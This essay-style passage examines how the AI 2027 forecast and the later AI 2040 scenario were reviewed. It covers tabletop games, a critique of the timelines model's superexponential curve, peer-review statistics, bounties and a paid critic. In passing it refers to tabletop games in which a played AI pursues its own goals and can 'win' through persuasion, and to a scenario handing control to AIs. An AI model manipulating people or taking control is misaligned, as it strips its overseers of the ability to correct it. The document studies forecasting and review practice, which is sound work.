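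No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about AI risk, so ignorance doesn't explain this, but the game itself might. Teams had victory conditions and often made the decision in the final turn, when players may prefer to take the risk and see what happens because, unlike a real government, they won't have to live with the result.

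Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper, and they shared lessons with each other, so their views were not independent. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. They were more comfortable playing Western characters than Chinese ones, and even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. That is a serious problem for anyone using a game to check how the Chinese government would behave, including in Kwa's "Optimal China". The game also left startups out of the main story, although startups went on to lead much of the progress in AI.

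### What to write down

The 17 completed forms suggest that a facilitator who has just run a four-hour game won't reliably write it up, so someone else should take notes during play. Before the game, the team should write down the opening position, the instructions for each role, everything the players can't change and the odds for the AI's goals. The authors should also write down what they expect to happen. Otherwise they may decide afterwards that they had expected the outcome all along, and nobody will know how often the games surprised them.

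During play, the note-taker needs to record each contested action, the facilitator's ruling, the odds and the dice roll. An outsider can then see whether the AI won because of a clever plan or because the facilitator thought AIs are very persuasive. The notes can still follow the Chatham House Rule by referring to roles such as "China" or "the safety team" and describing the players only by general background. The team should keep these notes for every game, including the dull ones, so that it can report how many games ended in war and not just that a few did.

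The notes also need to link events in the game to changes in the draft. A useful entry might record that in the ninth game China offered a pause in the second turn, the facilitator gave it a one-in-three chance of success, the roll failed, and the authors rewrote the summer of 2027 to explain why China never makes that offer.

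## What the reviewers missed, and how later reviews were changed

The tabletop exercises started from a point when a superhuman coder already existed, so they couldn't test when one would arrive. Only the timelines model estimated that date. In June 2025, about two months after the launch, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which was almost as long as the timelines supplement. According to Lifland, none of AI 2027's reviewers had raised the criticisms in titotal's post.

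### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two methods. The simpler one extends METR's measured trend in AI time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with an AI that completes 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and estimates when the time horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, while Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half would be enough. Both took the current doubling time to be 4.5 months.

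Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45% chance that it would shrink and a 10% chance that it would grow. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. If it shrinks, the model makes each doubling take 10% less time than the last, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for n doublings is:

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings take about 29 months and 40 take about 44. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. After that the formula stops making sense. For example, when titotal tried it for 2030, the answer was a complex number.

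The 45 months don't depend on the starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still around the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, though, presumably because about half of the simulations don't use this curve.

Reaching Lifland's threshold from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, if a year has 2,000 working hours. On this curve, they take about 37 months, before the model's other adjustments. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only eight months. If the doubling time were constant, those extra doublings would add more than 13 years.

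The same problem appears with more realistic inputs than 15 nanoseconds. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes delays the result by less than a month, so AI's current ability barely affects the forecast. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. Changing it to 5% lengthens the forecast from 37 months to 51, and changing it to 15% shortens it to 28. The model had ranges for most of its inputs but not for this one, and titotal found no explanation for the choice of 10%. This was probably the critique's most useful point, because a range would have shown readers how much the result depended on a guess.

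The authors still defend the general shape of the curve. They argue that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon's growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Lifland told Filan in August 2026 that he now gives this kind of growth about a 90% chance, with a wide range of estimates for its strength.

Other problems were plain mistakes. A bug in the code made the model fit the past badly. One argument for faster growth, about the shrinking delay between training an AI and releasing it, actually implied slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove it. The team admitted in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that it hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it, a test that a reviewer could have asked for without any expertise in AI.

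### Why a hundred readers didn't find it

Lifland later said that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team sent the write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it. The team also asked a few FutureSearch forecasters to review the timelines work, mainly to get their estimates for the inputs. It didn't ask them whether the model made sense, though they said they preferred the second method.

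That method adds up the months needed to close several gaps between an AI that does well on a research benchmark and a superhuman coder. The forecasters disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about many of these gaps. For example, they thought it would take about 18 months for AIs to learn to work without ready-made feedback, compared with Lifland's 6 and Jurkovic's 3. Their median from this method was 2032, while Lifland's was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. Asking the forecasters for numbers therefore revealed a large disagreement, but it gave them little reason to examine how the code turned those numbers into dates.

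Even looking at the code might not have been enough to catch the problems. One reader reports in *The practical value of flawed models* that they tried the simulation before titotal's critique and set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missed how strange the curve was, along with several other problems.

Many people can receive a draft and still miss an error if few of them read the part that contains it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people receive a draft and that anyone who reads the part with an error has a 5% chance of spotting it. If all 100 read that part, the chance that at least one of them spots the error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. But if each person has only a 3% chance of reading that part, each has a 0.15% chance of spotting the error, and the chance that anyone does is about 14%.

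Both figures assume that readers spot or miss things independently. If they share so many assumptions that 100 of them are only as good as 20 independent readers, the figures fall to 64% and 3%.

Reviewers also miss many errors in papers they do read. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported a trial in which they inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The 221 who returned reviews found two weaknesses on average, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no real difference. Sara Schroter and colleagues published a similar trial in 2008, with nine major errors in each of three papers. The BMJ's reviewers found an average of about 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training them helped only slightly.

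Readers who find an average of 2.6 out of nine errors catch 29% of them. If five such readers worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch a given error is about 82%, compared with 14% for 100 people who mostly don't open the file. The real figure would be lower than 82%, because some errors are harder to see than others and reviewers tend to find the same ones. Still, AI 2027 would probably have gained more from five people who had agreed to run the code than from another hundred readers of the story.

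### Was the model only a sanity check?

Habryka thought critics were giving the timelines model too much attention. He compared the model to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post, meant to check that an idea isn't crazy, and wondered whether AI 2027 would have been better without supplements. A reader replied that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not produced the story.

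Kokotajlo thought that Habryka was partly right but gave the supplements too little credit. The year 2027 originally came from Kokotajlo's median in early 2024, which he based on arguments about training AIs to carry out long tasks and on a very crude version of what became the second method. The published model came later and served mostly as a check, though it helped move his median to 2028.

The check was weaker than it looked. With the central doubling time, the disputed curve makes the time horizon infinite before 2029, whatever the AI's starting ability, so simulations that used this curve could hardly have shown that the forecast was ten years too early. The simulations with a constant doubling time could have, so the check still had some value.

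Readers had good reasons to think the model was the basis of the story. The website presented the supplements as the research behind the predictions, and Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes pointed to the supplements' length as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He said he hadn't considered adding a prominent note to the timelines supplement explaining that many of its inputs were intuitive guesses. He still hesitated to add one, in case people concluded that the forecast was useless. That seems like the wrong choice, since a reader who learns about the guesses from a critic will probably trust the forecast even less.

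Lifland had already begun revising the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback. With his inputs, the corrections together moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the mistakes titotal pointed out accounted for nine months of the shift, and most of the rest came from corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. A 30% chance would not have made 2027 implausible, so the team probably would have kept the story's dates even if it had found the errors before the launch, but its case for them would have been noticeably weaker.

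The team replaced the model in December 2025. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), full automation of coding arrives about three to five years later than in the old model, largely because the team now expected AI to help less before that point. Lifland also chose the strength of the curve more carefully. He first wrote down estimates of how hard it was to get from one time horizon to another, without seeing what they implied for the curve, and then picked the strength that fitted them best. This makes it harder for a forecaster to adjust an input until the date looks right.

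### Would stricter review have helped?

Habryka called AI 2027's review the most intense he had seen for a big writing project, in response to the charge that AI 2027 had skipped technical debate. His claim is consistent with the model having serious problems, because most of the reviewers' attention went to the story. The commenter he was arguing with suspected that Ajeya Cotra's earlier report on AI timelines, "bio anchors", had received better feedback.

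The climate researcher who wanted experts, including sceptics, to vouch for such work was worried about its effect on readers' mental health. Kokotajlo replied that approval from sceptics might make this worse, since frightened readers would find the scenario harder to dismiss. Vouching is also hard to make work, because serious sceptics may never approve a forecast they think is wrong, and their approval means little if the authors can replace them. Vouching might have made someone check the model more carefully before endorsing it, although the BMJ's signed reviews give little reason to expect that.

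The researcher's other proposal, to publish experts' comments beside the text, seems better because nobody has to agree. But it would have revealed the problem with the curve only if one of the experts had looked at the code, so the authors would need to assign someone to review each supplement.

### Paying critics after publication

AI 2027's bounties attracted this kind of checking. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, well above the advertised minimums. Mowshowitz argued in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that the way to get such a thoughtful critique is to publish the wrong answer at length and then listen to the feedback.

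Correcting a model after publication works quite well for improving the model but less well for informing people who have already read about it. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and few of them will have seen the corrections. The $500 payment was also small for the work involved, since titotal had read the code, derived the missing equations and drawn about a dozen graphs in his spare time.

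A bounty also can't direct critics to the parts that most need checking. Lifland was surprised that so much of the best criticism concerned the timelines model, and wished more of it had addressed the story or the takeoff model, which he considers more important. One reader suggested that the timelines model was worse, because the team had put less work into it, and that it mattered more to the headline claim. It was also easier to check, since anyone can run 300 lines of code with a different input, which isn't possible with a story about Chinese politics.

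The prize for alternative scenarios had a similar weakness. titotal entered "Slopworld", which the team recommended as a guide to the future he expects. But he said explicitly that it was not a forecast, so its accuracy can't really be compared with that of AI 2027. The team also offered to bet with people who disagreed. To bet, both sides have to agree on exactly what would prove them wrong, but bets are usually settled too late to improve the text.

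### The paid critic of AI 2040

AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and China agree to control AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040.

This time the team paid a part-time consultant, who spent much of the previous year criticising the scenario and suggesting improvements. He appears to have been Richard Ngo, one of the former OpenAI employees thanked in AI 2027. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also lists Ngo among the scenario's constructive critics. The team acted on only some of the consultant's suggestions, then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the launch and didn't review what he wrote. He warned readers that he wasn't fully unbiased, since the team had paid for the criticism.

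His first objection was that readers can't tell which parts of the scenario the authors want. The handover of control to AIs in 2040 could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, or only the best one they consider realistic. This makes the scenario hard to review, because an objection that something won't happen calls for a different change than an objection that it shouldn't. He had recommended removing every date after the US–China deal, but the authors kept the dates and put one in the title. He worried that, as with AI 2027, they had chosen a catchy title that didn't convey the main message.

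He also thought that the authors underrated his other criticisms because they expected superintelligence so soon, and that they had accepted a sudden jump in AI abilities too uncritically. Kokotajlo strongly disputed the second point and cited his record of predictions. The exchange suggests that a year of paid criticism had not settled their most basic disagreement, though readers could see it on launch day. He also objected that the scenario focuses too much on a race with China and too little on politics within each country, but that criticism concerns the plan itself and reveals less about how the team reviewed it.

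Publishing the leftover objections clearly improves on an acknowledgements list. But readers still can't see the objections the authors accepted, so they can't judge how much the consultant changed. He also came from the same circle as many of AI 2027's reviewers, and one person can't check everything. The scenario has more than a dozen supplements, compared with AI 2027's five, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Soon after the launch, a commenter pointed out that footnote 99 had world GDP growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, when the authors evidently meant 200 times. The mistake is harmless, but it suggests few people had read the footnotes closely.

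CFG instead convened independent experts with different kinds of AI expertise for structured feedback sessions, and went through several rounds of comments. In such a session, an organiser can make sure that someone discusses every important part, which is difficult when 100 people read a document in their own time. CFG also exchanged informal feedback with other scenario writers, including the AI 2027 team, so its reviewers weren't entirely separate from AI 2027's circle. It hasn't shown which mistakes the sessions caught, so it is hard to tell whether they worked better than AI 2027's comments.

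### Whether review made the forecast more accurate

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Kokotajlo has said, however, that AI companies' revenue grew faster than in the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called the predictions remarkably accurate so far.

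None of this shows that the reviewers helped. The 2025 predictions came mostly from extending trends, so the authors might have made nearly the same ones without outside readers. A reviewer could also have made the forecast worse by talking the authors out of a prediction that would have come true.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has bet that AI 2027 will turn out to be less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, which had far less outside review. AI 2027 could lose even if its reviewers improved it a great deal, because the two texts cover different years and AI 2027 attempts the period that Kokotajlo found too confusing to include in 2021. Grading the full draft from December 2024 and the published version on the same questions would be a fairer test of the review, because the authors spent the months between them responding to feedback.
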